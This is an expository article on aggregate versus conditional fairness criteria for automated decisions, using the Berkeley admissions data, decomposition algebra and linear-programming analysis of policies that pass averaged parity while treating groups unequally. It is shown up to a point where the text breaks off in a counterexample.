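# Aggregate and conditional fairness criteria in automated decisions, and whether the weaker one can be gamed

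## What do aggregate and conditional fairness tests compare?

Fairness tests for automated decisions use statistics to check whether a system gives favourable decisions equally often to different groups of people. The decision may be about a loan, a university place, a job interview or release from jail before trial. Banks, employers and courts now leave part of this work to models fitted to past cases, and these models can reproduce past discrimination. An aggregate test compares whole groups, either directly or on average after an adjustment. A conditional test compares members of different groups who are alike in some way that may legitimately affect the decision, such as the department they applied to or the income they declared. The same set of decisions can pass one test and fail the other.

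### Three definitions

D is the decision, and D=1 is the favourable one. P is the protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex that the decision must not depend on directly. When there are two groups, P is 0 or 1. X is the stratum, a set of people alike in a feature that may legitimately affect the decision. The selection rate a(x,p) is the share of group p in stratum x that gets the favourable decision. If 100 women apply to a chemistry department and 30 get in, the selection rate for women in chemistry is 30%.

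*Raw parity* holds when the two groups have equal selection rates overall:

Pr(D=1 | P=1) = Pr(D=1 | P=0)

Computer scientists usually call this demographic parity or statistical parity. Strata play no part in it.

*Averaged parity* brings the strata in and then adds them up. An auditor takes the gap between the groups in each stratum, weights it by the stratum's share of all the people, and sums the results with their signs. The total must be zero:

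Σₓ Pr(x) × (a(x,1) − a(x,0)) = 0

Gaps in opposite directions can cancel. If group 1 is ten points ahead in one department and ten points behind in another of the same size, the sum is zero and the system passes the aggregate test.

*Parity within strata* holds when the gap is zero in every stratum:

a(x,1) = a(x,0) for every x

The conditional test is commonly called conditional demographic parity. A system fails it if any department has a gap. Meeting it also guarantees averaged parity, because if every department's gap is zero, the average gap is zero.

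Raw parity and averaged parity are both aggregate conditions, but they use different weights. Raw parity compares overall selection rates. A group's overall rate is the average of its rates in the strata, weighted by the share of that group in each stratum: Pr(D=1 | P=p) = Σₓ Pr(x | p) × a(x,p). If men and women apply to different departments, their rates are therefore weighted differently. Averaged parity uses the same weights for both groups, as though men and women had applied to each department in the same proportions.

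Statisticians state these conditions in terms of independence. Two things are independent when learning one does not change the odds of the other. Raw parity means that D is independent of P, so knowing an applicant's sex does not help someone guess whether the applicant was admitted. Parity within strata means that D is independent of P *given* X, so knowing the applicant's sex does not help someone who already knows the department. It may still help someone who does not know the department, because sex is a clue to which department the applicant chose. Conditional independence allows this indirect link between sex and admission but no other.

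### The Berkeley admissions case

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the autumn of 1973, when 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied to 101 departments and inter-departmental majors. Berkeley admitted 44.3% of the men and 34.6% of the women, and allegations of bias followed. Because each department made its own admissions decisions, Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell compared admissions within departments. They reported in *Science* in 1975 that the disadvantage to women largely disappeared at that level.

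The six largest departments show how this can happen. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (Ding, 2023) reprints the counts used to calculate the rates below.

| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted | Gap (women minus men) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% | +20 points |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% | +5 |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% | −3 |
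| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% | +2 |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% | −4 |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% | +1 |

Together the six departments admitted 44.5% of their male applicants and 30.4% of their female applicants. Yet women had the higher admission rate in four of the six, and trailed by only three or four percentage points in the other two. The overall gap arose because men and women applied to the departments in different proportions. About half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted nearly two thirds of their applicants, but only 7% of the women did. The other 93% of the women applied to departments that rejected most applicants of both sexes.

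This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that appears in separate groups of data disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Edward H. Simpson described it in a 1951 paper. *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, 2011) gives a cleaner, invented example. A university has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants and two programmes. Medicine admits 20% of applicants of each sex, and computer science admits 40%. If 800 of the women choose medicine and 800 of the men choose computer science, the university admits 24% of women and 36% of men, although neither programme treats the sexes differently. Hardt and Recht see nothing mathematically surprising in such results. They argue that the discomfort comes from misreading conditional probabilities. An overall admission rate depends on both how departments decide and where people apply, but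 readers tend to take it as a measure of how departments decide.

Averaging across departments also changes the Berkeley result. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, recomputed the overall admission rates for the six departments, weighting each department's rates for men and women by its total number of applicants. The averaged rates were 39% for men and 43% for women. Women are 14 points behind in the raw comparison and about four points ahead in the averaged one. In the comparison within strata, which has a separate result for each department, they range from four points behind to twenty ahead.

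Almost all of the averaged four-point gap comes from department A, which had about a fifth of the applicants and a gap of twenty points. The gaps in the other five departments were +5, −3, +2, −4 and +1 points, which cancel to less than a tenth of a point once weighted. An auditor who applied the averaged test to those five alone would find almost perfect parity. That would be harmless here, because the gaps are small and could be due to chance, but gaps of forty points could cancel in the same way.

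The study by Bickel and his co-authors made the stratified comparison famous, but its best-known conclusion, that there was a "small but statistically significant bias in favor of women", also relied on aggregation. They combined the departments into summary statistics by several methods, including one by the statistician R. A. Fisher.

They still saw a problem, writing that women were "shunted by their socialisation and education" toward fields that were more crowded and less well funded. Loftus and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, complain that retellings often omit this. In their view, the outcome can still be judged unfair because of what lies behind the choice of department, even if every admissions committee behaved properly. This limits the conditional test. Anyone who stratifies by department has decided that differences arising from the choice of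 department are acceptable, or at least someone else's responsibility, and no calculation on the admissions data can settle whether that is right.

### How the conditional criterion entered computer science

Researchers who study discrimination in data adopted conditional measures late. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) gives the rough order. Statistical tests came first and showed whether a difference between groups was larger than chance would produce. Then came measures of the size of the difference. The most popular of these in early work on machine learning was the gap in overall selection rates, where a gap of zero is raw parity. Conditional measures, which allow for legitimate explanations of the difference, followed.

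Žliobaitė and colleagues (2011) argued for the change from aggregate to conditional tests. Existing methods altered a model or its data until the two groups had equal rates overall, which they said overcorrects when part of the difference has an acceptable explanation. In a standard set of income records, women worked an average of 36.4 hours a week and men 42.4. A model forced to assign both sexes the same average income would assign men lower incomes than women for the same hours, which discriminates against men. In *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making*, Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders (2013) make the same argument about job applicants. If more of the men are highly educated, an employer who selects on education will hire more men, and they regard that difference as neither undesirable nor illegal.

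They proposed splitting the raw gap into an explainable part and a bad part. Suppose that medicine now admits 15% of women and 25% of men, and computer science admits 35% of women and 45% of men, with applicants distributed as before. Overall, the university admits 19% of women and 41% of men, a gap of 22 points. The explainable part is the gap that would remain if each programme admitted both sexes at the midpoint of its two rates, 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. The university would then admit 24% of women and 36% of men, a gap of 12 points due to where they applied. The remaining 10 points are the bad discrimination that a method should remove.

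The fairness criterion and the measure of bad discrimination do not match, which affects everything built on the idea. The criterion requires equal rates within each programme, and the correction procedure adjusts each programme until the rates meet. The measure, however, is a single number. It weights the gap within each programme by the average of the two groups' shares of applicants there, then adds the weighted gaps with their signs. This is a form of averaged parity with slightly different weights. The mismatch makes no difference in the example, where men lead by ten points in both programmes. But if men led by ten points in medicine and women by ten in computer science, the measure would be zero.

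Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, applied the criterion to pretrial detention, calling it conditional statistical parity. Under their definition, courts detain equal proportions of each racial group after controlling for a limited set of "legitimate" risk factors (the quotation marks are theirs). For instance, courts should detain black and white defendants with the same number of prior convictions at equal rates. They connect the criterion with the older idea of fairness through blindness, keeping race out of the algorithm's inputs, and note that it is hard to find features that do not correlate at least partially with race.

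Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, showed that much of the field had been using one definition with different variables. They observe that any claim of discrimination is a comparison. A woman at a consulting firm who says she earns less than the men in her position has chosen those men as her comparison group, and has implicitly accepted that the firm may pay other positions differently. Conditional parity requires the distribution of some result to be the same for every group once a chosen variable is fixed. The definition becomes raw parity when no variable is fixed, and the Berkeley comparison when the department is fixed. Even counterfactual fairness, which concerns what a model would have predicted had the person belonged to another group, fits the definition within a causal model of how the data arose.

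Equalized odds, another widely used criterion, is conditional parity where the conditioning variable is the true outcome. A lender must approve the same share of each group among people who would repay a loan, and the same share of each group among those who would default. An auditor needs outcome data to check this, but often has only the decisions.

Ritov and colleagues also noticed that raw parity permits unequal treatment within segments of the population if the disparities "cancel out" on average, a weakness the Berkeley arithmetic suggests. They remarked in passing that this is rare in practice. Conditioning has since spread beyond computer science. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) returns to the Berkeley data and argues for conditional demographic parity in the context of European non-discrimination law.

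### Why aggregate tests remain popular

Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport*, call demographic parity "arguably the most widely studied fairness criterion to date" and find very little work on its conditional counterpart. Some of this imbalance is habit, but aggregate tests also have important practical advantages for regulators and engineers.

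An aggregate test yields one number, which a regulator can publish, set a threshold for and use to compare firms. US courts, for example, look at whether one group's selection rate falls below 80% of another's. A conditional test on Berkeley's graduate division yields up to 101 gaps, one per department, and someone has to decide how to interpret them. At the usual 5% significance level, about five of 101 fair departments would look biased by chance.

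The conditional comparison also needs much more data than the aggregate one. Department B admitted 17 of its 25 female applicants. If it had admitted two fewer, the women's rate would have dropped from 68% to 60%, from five points above the men's rate to three points below it. Two fewer admissions among all 1,835 women in the six departments would have changed the overall women's rate by only a tenth of a point. Finer strata make the problem worse. Dividing each of the 101 departments into five bands of undergraduate grades would leave about 25 applicants per cell, men and women together. Ghassemi and colleagues name this as a main obstacle to enforcing the conditional criterion as well as to checking it. A separate model for each stratum may perform badly where a stratum has little data, and may be infeasible where there are many strata.

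Raw parity also lets an auditor avoid deciding which features are legitimate. Ritov and colleagues think it is the right standard in some settings, such as admission to public secondary schools, where family background should make no difference and a lottery often decides. In other settings, people disagree about which features are legitimate, and the choice can determine the result. In the income records that Žliobaitė and colleagues used, family relationship accounts for a large part of the gap between men and women, but two of its values are "husband" and "wife", so adjusting for it is very nearly the same as adjusting for sex. They leave the choice of features to the law or to domain experts. A regulator without clear law or agreed experts may well prefer a test that does not require this choice.

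Averaged parity lacks this last advantage, because it needs strata just as the conditional test does. But Yang, Xiao and Mazaheri (2026), in *Masking Causality and Conditional Dependence*, point out that it is statistically tractable and adds only a single linear constraint to an optimisation problem, whereas parity within strata adds one for every stratum. An auditor who uses it also avoids having to test for conditional independence, which is known to be hard. The formula is also familiar, because statisticians use the same weighted sum to estimate the average effect of a treatment after adjusting for differences between patients. Averaged parity is therefore the obvious choice for an engineer who wants to adjust for department and still have one number to optimise against.

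## Is the aggregate condition really the weaker one?

Condition A is weaker than condition B if every system that meets B also meets A, but some systems that meet A do not meet B. Averaged parity is weaker than parity within strata. Raw parity is not, because a system can treat groups equally in every stratum and still have unequal totals. It can also have equal totals while treating groups unequally in every stratum, so neither condition implies the other.

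As Yang and colleagues point out, averaged parity lets opposite gaps cancel. This happens because it is a single equation, however many strata there are. A university with six departments could choose the gaps in five of them, within limits, and use the sixth to balance the sum, which makes a masked policy possible.

### Splitting the raw gap

The relation between raw and averaged parity takes a short derivation. The raw gap is the difference between the two groups' overall selection rates:

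Raw gap = Σₓ Pr(x | 1) × a(x,1) − Σₓ Pr(x | 0) × a(x,0)

The averaged gap has the same form, except that both groups get the weight Pr(x), the stratum's share of all the people. That share is a blend of the two groups' shares:

Pr(x) = Pr(P=1) × Pr(x | 1) + Pr(P=0) × Pr(x | 0)

It follows that Pr(x | 1) exceeds Pr(x) by Pr(P=0) × [Pr(x | 1) − Pr(x | 0)], and that Pr(x | 0) falls short of Pr(x) by Pr(P=1) times the same difference. Putting these into the raw gap and collecting terms gives:

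Raw gap = averaged gap + Σₓ [Pr(x | 1) − Pr(x | 0)] × [Pr(P=0) × a(x,1) + Pr(P=1) × a(x,0)]

The second part is the composition term. Its first bracket is the difference between the groups' shares in a stratum, and its second is a blend of their selection rates there. The term is large when one group is concentrated in strata with high selection rates. It is zero when both groups have the same distribution over the strata.

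In the six Berkeley departments, with women as group 1, the raw gap of −14 points splits into an averaged gap of +4 and a composition term of −18.

Social scientists have long used splits of this kind. Economists use the Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition, from two 1973 papers, which divides a difference in group means into two parts using regression. *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026) calls these parts a structure effect and a composition effect. The Kitagawa decomposition works directly on the strata. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) notes that the composition parts of the two decompositions closely correspond if the regression has an indicator for every stratum.

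Under this split, raw parity requires the averaged gap and the composition term to add up to zero, which can happen when neither is zero.

### Equal totals, unequal treatment

Ghassemi and colleagues give an example of a bank that approves loans for men and women in three income bands.

| Income band | Share of men | Share of women | Men approved | Women approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
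| Medium | 30% | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| Low | 60% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The bank approves half of the men and half of the women, so raw parity holds exactly. Yet in every income band, a woman's chance of approval is 20 points lower than a man's. The women's higher incomes raise their overall approval rate by 20 points, and the bank's treatment of them lowers it by the same amount.

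An auditor who used averaged parity would find the problem. The gap is −20 points in each band, so the average is −20 points. Averaged parity is therefore enough to detect discrimination that always runs in the same direction, even when the totals match.

Now suppose the bank applies the men's approval rates of 80%, 60% and 40% to everyone. Parity within strata holds, so averaged parity does too. But overall, the bank approves 70% of the women and 50% of the men. A regulator who looked only at totals would object to this policy, even though it treats applicants with the same income alike, and would have passed the earlier policy that penalised women.

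Raw parity also depends on choices that the decision-maker does not control. Žliobaitė and colleagues simulated 10,000 male and 10,000 female applicants to a university. Their admission rule took five points from each woman's test score, added five to each man's, and set a higher bar for medicine than for computer science. The admission rates matched those in their earlier example, where men's rate was ten percentage points higher in both programmes. They then kept this bias fixed and varied the share of women who chose medicine, with men making the opposite choices.

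The gap within each programme stays at ten points, but the overall gap changes with the share of women who choose medicine. When 80% of the women choose it, the overall admission rate is 22 points higher for men. When 25% do, the university admits 30% of each sex, so raw parity holds. When hardly any do, the overall rate is nearly ten points higher for women.

If the two groups have the same distribution over the strata, the composition term is zero and the raw gap equals the averaged gap. Parity within strata then implies raw parity. Raw parity can still hold without parity within strata, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel, so raw parity is the strictly weaker condition in this case.

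### An average depends on its weights

Averaged parity weights each stratum by its share of all the people, which is one of several defensible choices. In a Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition, the analyst has to pick a reference for valuing the difference in composition, such as the men's rates, the women's rates or the midpoint, and that choice also fixes the weights on the gaps. If the men's rates are the reference, the remaining gaps are weighted by the women's distribution over the strata. Ghassemi and colleagues list three options for weighting strata in their own measures: equal weights, each stratum's share of the whole population, or the average of its shares in the groups.

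The choice matters a great deal in the Berkeley data. These are the averaged gaps for the six departments under five sets of weights:

| Weight given to each department | Averaged gap (women minus men) |
|---|---|
| Share of women's applications | +0.1 points |
| Share of men's applications | +7.1 |
| Average of those two shares | +3.6 |
| Share of all applications | +4.3 |
| Equal weight | +3.6 |

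When departments are weighted by women's applications, Berkeley almost exactly satisfies averaged parity. Had each department admitted women at its rate for men, Berkeley would have admitted two fewer of the 1,835 women who applied. When departments are weighted by men's applications, women's average admission rate is seven percentage points higher than men's. The difference between the two results comes mainly from department A, where women did best relative to men and which received 31% of men's applications but only 6% of women's.

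None of these weightings is wrong, since each compares the groups on a different mix of applications. But a regulator who asks for a zero average without fixing the weights leaves the requirement undefined, and a firm could pick the weights that suit it. Parity within strata avoids this problem because it involves no weights.

### A "conditional" metric that is an average

Some software for measuring bias uses the word "conditional" for an average. Amazon SageMaker Clarify, which Amazon Web Services launched in December 2020, reports a metric called conditional demographic disparity. *Amazon SageMaker Clarify* (Hardt, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the formula, which follows a proposal in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*. In each stratum, the software subtracts the disadvantaged group's share of the accepted applicants from its share of the rejected ones. It then averages these signed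 differences, weighting each by the number of people in its stratum.

The figure for a single stratum is sound. Let s be women's share of the applicants there and r the stratum's overall selection rate. Some algebra turns the figure into:

[s(1 − s) / r(1 − r)] × (men's selection rate − women's selection rate)

A stratum's figure is zero exactly when the two rates are equal, provided that the stratum contains both sexes and both decisions. Checking that every stratum's figure was zero would therefore test parity within strata. But Clarify's headline number is the sum of these figures, so positive and negative ones can cancel.

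Suppose two departments each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. One admits 60 men and 40 women, and the other admits 40 men and 60 women. In the first department, women make up 60% of those rejected and 40% of those admitted, a difference of +0.2. The difference in the second is −0.2, so the metric averages to zero, although each department has a 20-point gap in admission rates. AWS's *Conditional Demographic Disparity in Predicted Labels (CDDPL)* accurately describes values near zero as no disparity "on average", but a user relying on the metric's name could easily expect zero to mean no disparity within each department.

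The metric also differs slightly from averaged parity, because the fraction in front of the rates changes the weights. The fraction is large for departments that accept almost nobody or almost everybody. At Berkeley, department F admitted about 6% of its applicants, and the admission rate for women was one percentage point higher than for men. Department E admitted about a quarter, and the rate for women was four points lower. The metric gives department F more weight than department E, even after allowing for F's larger number of applicants. A system can therefore have an averaged gap of zero and a nonzero value on Clarify's metric, or the reverse.

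AWS's page *Conditional Demographic Disparity (CDD)*, which covers the version of the metric for recorded decisions, uses Berkeley admissions as its example. Women were 46% of the rejected applicants and 32% of the accepted ones, a disparity of 0.14 before any adjustment. Applying the conditional formula to the six departments gives about −0.02, a slight advantage for women. This corrects the misleading total, as AWS intended, but it also hides the two departments where women did worse. Hardt, Chen and colleagues overlook the same two departments when they write that women had the higher admission rate in each department.

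AWS closed Clarify to new customers in the summer of 2026, but the formula will probably stay in use. AWS's *Clarify availability change* advises users to compute the bias metrics themselves from the published definitions. A team that does so has to calculate each stratum's figure before summing them, so keeping those figures would take almost no extra work.

### When both conditions can hold

A regulator might hope to require raw parity and parity within strata together. Under parity within strata, both groups have the same rate a(x) in each stratum, and the averaged gap is zero. Only the composition term is left:

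Raw gap = Σₓ [Pr(x | 1) − Pr(x | 0)] × a(x)

Both conditions hold when this sum is zero. With two strata, the sum is the difference between the groups' shares in the first stratum times the difference between the two strata's selection rates. This product is zero only if the groups have the same distribution over the strata, or if the system selects people at the same rate in both and so makes no use of the strata.

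An impossibility result for equalized odds, where the true outcome defines the strata, has the same form. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) reports that a system can meet both equalized odds and raw parity only if the groups have equal rates of the outcome or the system's predictions are useless, meaning that the lender approves people who would default at the same rate as people who would repay.

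Souverain, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing Fairness in AI Classification*, found this conflict in real data. They trained a model on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, then used their own software, FairDream, set to aim for raw parity, to reduce the difference between people aged 17–29 and those aged 29–37. The corrected model predicted a high income for 89% of the younger high earners and 88% of the older ones. Among people who earned less, it did so for 3% of the younger group and 4% of the older one, so parity within strata was nearly perfect. Overall, though, it predicted a high income for 16% of the younger group and 59% of the older one.

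Almost all of that 43-point gap arises because the older group had more high earners. In the data they tested, 65% of the older people were high earners, compared with 15% of the younger ones. No model could have closed the gap and kept the rates equal within each income class unless it stopped distinguishing high earners from the rest.

With three or more strata, both conditions can hold even when approval rates differ between strata and the two groups are distributed differently across them. Suppose that a bank approves 60%, 50% and 40% of applicants in the high, medium and low income bands, whatever their sex. If 40% of the men are in the high band, 20% in the medium and 40% in the low, while the women divide 20%, 60% and 20%, the bank approves 50% of each sex. The men's larger share in the high band offsets their larger share in the low band. This balance depends on a coincidence between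 the applicants' incomes and the bank's approval rates, and a change in either would upset it.

Even that is impossible with the applicants in the loan table by Ghassemi and colleagues. Women outnumber men in the high band by the same margin as men outnumber women in the low band, so both conditions hold only if the two bands have equal approval rates. To meet both, a bank that never approves a richer band less often than a poorer one would have to approve everyone at the same rate.

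### What a regulator gives up

Where the groups differ in composition, a regulator who enforces raw parity usually has to give up either equal treatment of comparable people or the use of the feature that makes them comparable. The bank that approves everyone at the men's rates, for example, approves 70% of women and 50% of men overall. It could equalise these totals by cutting the women's rate by 20 points in every band, which produces the discriminatory table above. *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (2020) warns that raw parity can come "at the cost of discrimination" where groups differ in their underlying rates. The bank could instead approve 50% of every band, which treats both sexes alike but ignores income. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, count it as a drawback of raw parity that an algorithm can meet it without responding to any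 data.

Parity within strata has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't limit the gap in overall approval rates. For the applicants in the loan table, a bank that treats the sexes alike within bands has a raw gap equal to half the difference between its high-band and low-band approval rates. If it approves everyone in the high band and no one in the low band, women's overall approval rate is 50 points higher than men's, and the bank still passes. Patty and Penn also observe that the conditional criterion requires the same treatment for people with the same permissible traits, so a regulator could not have a lender offset a group's lower incomes by approving more of its members within each band.

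Requiring parity within strata may also reduce accuracy. The simplest way to guarantee such parity is to let the model use only the legitimate features, and Ghassemi and colleagues found that such a model predicted much worse than one with more information.

A regulator who requires only averaged parity is guaranteed neither aggregate nor conditional parity. The groups' overall rates can still differ by the whole composition term, and comparable people can face unequal rates in every stratum as long as the gaps cancel in the average.

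## How can an optimised policy pass the averaged test and still treat groups unequally?

Averaged parity permits gaps that cancel, but a university with nothing to gain from unequal treatment could pass the averaged test by admitting comparable applicants at the same rate. Masked policies become a practical concern when they benefit the decision-maker, which depends on how much it gains from selecting people in each group and stratum.

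### Three versions of one problem

Yang, Xiao and Mazaheri (2026), in *Masked Unfairness*, write the decision-maker's task as a linear program. This is a search for the numbers that make a weighted sum as large as possible, within limits that are also weighted sums. Here the numbers are the selection rates a(x,p), one for each group in each stratum, so k strata give 2k of them. The reward r(x,p) is the average value to the decision-maker of selecting someone from group p in stratum x. For a university, it could be the share of such students who would graduate. Pr(x,p) is the share of all applicants who are in stratum x and group p. The decision-maker chooses the rates to maximise the total reward:

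Σ Pr(x,p) × a(x,p) × r(x,p)

Every rate must lie between 0 and 1, and the overall selection rate must equal a fixed number ρ:

Σ Pr(x,p) × a(x,p) = ρ

The second condition makes policies comparable. Without it, a university could raise its graduation rate by admitting only a handful of applicants who are almost certain to graduate.

Without a fairness constraint, the optimal policy fills places from the group and stratum with the highest reward, then the next highest, and so on until the places run out.

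With parity within strata, both groups must have the same rate in each stratum, so what counts is the stratum's average reward:

Pr(1 | x) × r(x,1) + Pr(0 | x) × r(x,0)

Here Pr(1 | x) is the share of stratum x that belongs to group 1. The best policy, called the equal-treatment policy below, ranks the strata by this average and fills the places from the top.

Averaged parity replaces the separate equations for the strata with a single one, which sets the weighted sum of the gaps to zero. A simple ranking can't solve this version, but standard software can. The equal-treatment policy also satisfies averaged parity, so the best policy under averaged parity earns at least as much as equal treatment and no more than the best unconstrained policy. Masking is advantageous when the best policy under averaged parity earns strictly more than equal treatment.

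A linear program like this one always has an optimal solution at a corner of the permitted region. With two equations to satisfy, at most two of the 2k rates at a corner lie strictly between 0 and 1. So in all but at most two strata, the gap between the groups is either zero or 100 points, and a 100-point gap means that the university admits everyone from one group and no one from the other.

*Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2018) proposes an averaged constraint for decisions such as which calls to a child-protection hotline warrant a visit. It allows race to affect the decision through permitted features that predict abuse, but requires the remaining effect to be zero. To calculate that effect, the paper takes the gap in decisions between racial groups among families who are alike in the other features, then averages these gaps with their signs, so gaps in opposite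 directions can cancel. This is averaged parity with different weights, which come from the distribution of the permitted features in a reference group.

Their method includes a safeguard, however. The deployed policy ignores the recorded race and permitted features of each new case, and either averages over their possible values or replaces them with random draws from a fitted model. For a single decision, two families with the same remaining features then have the same chance of a visit whatever their race, which rules out masking between them. Ignoring this information can worsen outcomes. In a test on synthetic data, the average outcome under one learning method was 7.2 for the unrestricted policy, 6.1 for the fair one and 4.8 for the original decisions. A developer who adopted the averaged constraint without the safeguard would be solving the third version of the linear program.

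### An example with two departments

Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem using a university that has two departments and admits 10% of its applicants. They give their figures as shares of the applicant pool, and the table shows these as counts for 300 applicants and 30 places.

| Department | Group | Applicants | Would graduate | Admitted under equal treatment | Admitted under masked policy |
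|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0 | 20 | 50% | 3 | 10 |
| Large | 1 | 180 | 50% | 27 | 0 |
| Small | 0 | 80 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Small | 1 | 20 | 100% | 0 | 20 |
| Both | Both | 300 | | 30 | 30 |

Half of the applicants to the large department would graduate, compared with 40% in the small department (20 of the 80 in group 0 and all 20 in group 1). The equal-treatment policy therefore gives all 30 places to the large department and admits 15% of each group there. Fifteen of the 30 students graduate.

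The masked policy admits all 20 group-1 applicants to the small department and half of the 20 group-0 applicants to the large one. All 20 of the group-1 students graduate, as do five of the ten group-0 students, so the graduation rate is 25/30, or 5/6, compared with 1/2 under equal treatment.

In the large department, the masked policy admits 50% of group 0 and none of group 1, a gap of −50 points. In the small department, it admits none of group 0 and all of group 1, a gap of +100 points. The large department has two thirds of the applicants and the small one has a third, so the averaged gap is:

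2/3 × (−50) + 1/3 × (+100) = 0

The university rejects all 180 group-1 applicants to the large department, although they are just as likely to graduate as the group-0 applicants to that department. It does so only because it needs a negative gap there to offset the positive gap in the small department.

The masked policy also satisfies raw parity, so it passes both aggregate tests. It gives ten places to the 100 applicants in group 0 and 20 places to the 200 applicants in group 1, admitting 10% of each. Equal treatment is much further from raw parity. It admits 3% of group 0 and 13.5% of group 1, because all the places are in a department where 90% of the applicants belong to group 1. The masked policy's raw parity is a coincidence of the numbers in this example, and masked policies in general need not have it.

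With the masked policy, this university gets as many graduates as it would with no fairness constraint. An unconstrained university would also admit the 20 certain graduates first. It could then fill the other ten places from either group in the large department, since both have the same graduation rate, and would still end up with 25 graduates. Choosing all ten from group 0 produces the masked policy.

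### Where the gain comes from

Averaged parity compares the groups' selection rates, not the number of people admitted from each. Admitting one of the 20 group-0 applicants to the large department raises that group's rate there by five percentage points. The department has two thirds of all applicants, so the averaged gap moves by 3.3 points. Admitting one of the 20 group-1 applicants to the small department also raises that group's rate there by five points, but the department has only a third of all applicants, so the averaged gap moves by 1.7 points in the other direction.

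One admission of the first kind therefore offsets two of the second, leaving the averaged gap at zero. These three admissions produce 2.5 graduates on average, compared with 1.5 for three admissions under equal treatment. The masked policy consists of ten such sets of three.

Yang and colleagues turn this kind of swap into a lower bound on the gain from masking. Let i be the stratum with the highest average reward and j any other stratum. A bundle that takes group 0 from stratum i and group 1 from stratum j earns the following reward per place:

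R = [Pr(0 | i) × r(i,0) + Pr(1 | j) × r(j,1)] / [Pr(0 | i) + Pr(1 | j)]

The formula for the opposite swap is the same with the groups exchanged. If w is the average reward in stratum i, the gain from masking is at least ρ × (R − w) for the best available swap, or zero if no swap has an R above w. In the example, R is (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1) / (0.1 + 0.2), or 5/6, and w is 1/2. The bound is therefore 0.1 × 1/3, or one additional graduate for every 30 applicants. For 300 applicants that is ten, which equals the difference in the table.

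The bound applies only when places are scarce enough for the swap to fill all of them. The limit here is 30 places, because the tenth bundle uses the last of the group-1 applicants to the small department. With 75 places, the formula would give 25 more graduates, but the true gain would still be ten, because the only applicants more likely to graduate than those in the large department are the 20 who are certain to.

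### How much freedom the averaged constraint leaves

The equations in the linear program also determine how many of the 2k rates the decision-maker can choose freely. Averaged parity and the fixed selection rate each remove one free dimension, leaving 2k − 2. Parity within strata removes k dimensions and the fixed selection rate removes one more, leaving k − 1, which is half as many. With two departments, averaged parity leaves two free dimensions and parity within strata leaves one. With Berkeley's 101 departments, they would leave 200 and 100.

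Regulators normally allow some tolerance, because even a fair system shows small gaps by chance. Yang and colleagues show that the set of permitted policies shrinks in proportion to the tolerance under the averaged constraint, but in proportion to the tolerance's kth power under the stricter conditional constraint, where k is the number of strata. With ten strata, halving the tolerance halves the first set and cuts the second to about a thousandth of its size.

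To see how this freedom affects optimised policies, they generated 100,000 random worlds. Each world had random group and stratum shares, random rewards between 0 and 1, and a fixed selection rate of 25%. They solved the linear programs with two strata and again with ten. They then rescaled the total reward so that the equal-treatment policy scores 0 and the best unconstrained policy scores 1. The masked policy in the two-department example scores 1 on this scale.

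Loosening the limit on the gap within each stratum raised the reward gradually, while loosening the limit on the averaged gap by the same number of points raised it much faster, especially with ten strata. In a third set of runs, the averaged gap was kept at exactly zero while the limit within strata was loosened, and the reward rose roughly in a straight line. This third result is the most informative, because it shows that an optimiser that already passes the averaged test perfectly can gain more reward with each additional point of unequal treatment. The first two results are harder to compare, because a five-point limit on every stratum is much tighter than a five-point limit on their average.

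Yang and colleagues separately claim that there is a gain in each random world, and they offer a proof. A gain across a large collection of these worlds does not establish that claim. Counting dimensions does not establish it either, because a larger set of permitted policies may contain nothing better than the best policy in the smaller set.

### Do averaged constraints almost always produce masked policies?

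Yang and colleagues identify two possible sources of gain from masking. The groups' shares may differ from stratum to stratum, and people in the same group may bring different rewards in different strata. They prove correctly that masking gains nothing when both differences are absent. They also state a converse, that if either is present, masking beats equal treatment in all but a negligible set of cases. "Negligible" here means that the exceptions have zero volume among all possible combinations of shares and rewards, so a combination drawn at random would almost surely not be one of them. They state in a second theorem that the best policy under averaged parity is almost never an equal-treatment policy.

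Both theorems are false as stated. The proof of the first compares the return R from a swap with the average reward w under equal treatment. In most cases, the two would be equal only by coincidence. But the proof's conclusion that some swap almost surely has an R greater than w doesn't follow, because R may be smaller than w for every swap. The proof of the second theorem has the same flaw. It relies on the fact that the boundary between worlds where masking is beneficial and worlds where it isn't has zero volume, but this doesn't imply that masking is beneficial in nearly all worlds. The proof also uses a selection rule that omits the limit on the number of places.

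In a small counterexample, a university has 100 places and 400 applicants, 100 from each group in each of two departments. In the strong department, 92% of group 1 and 90% of group 0 would graduate, while in the weak department 10% of each group would. The rewards differ between departments, so the first theorem implies that masking should almost surely increase the reward.

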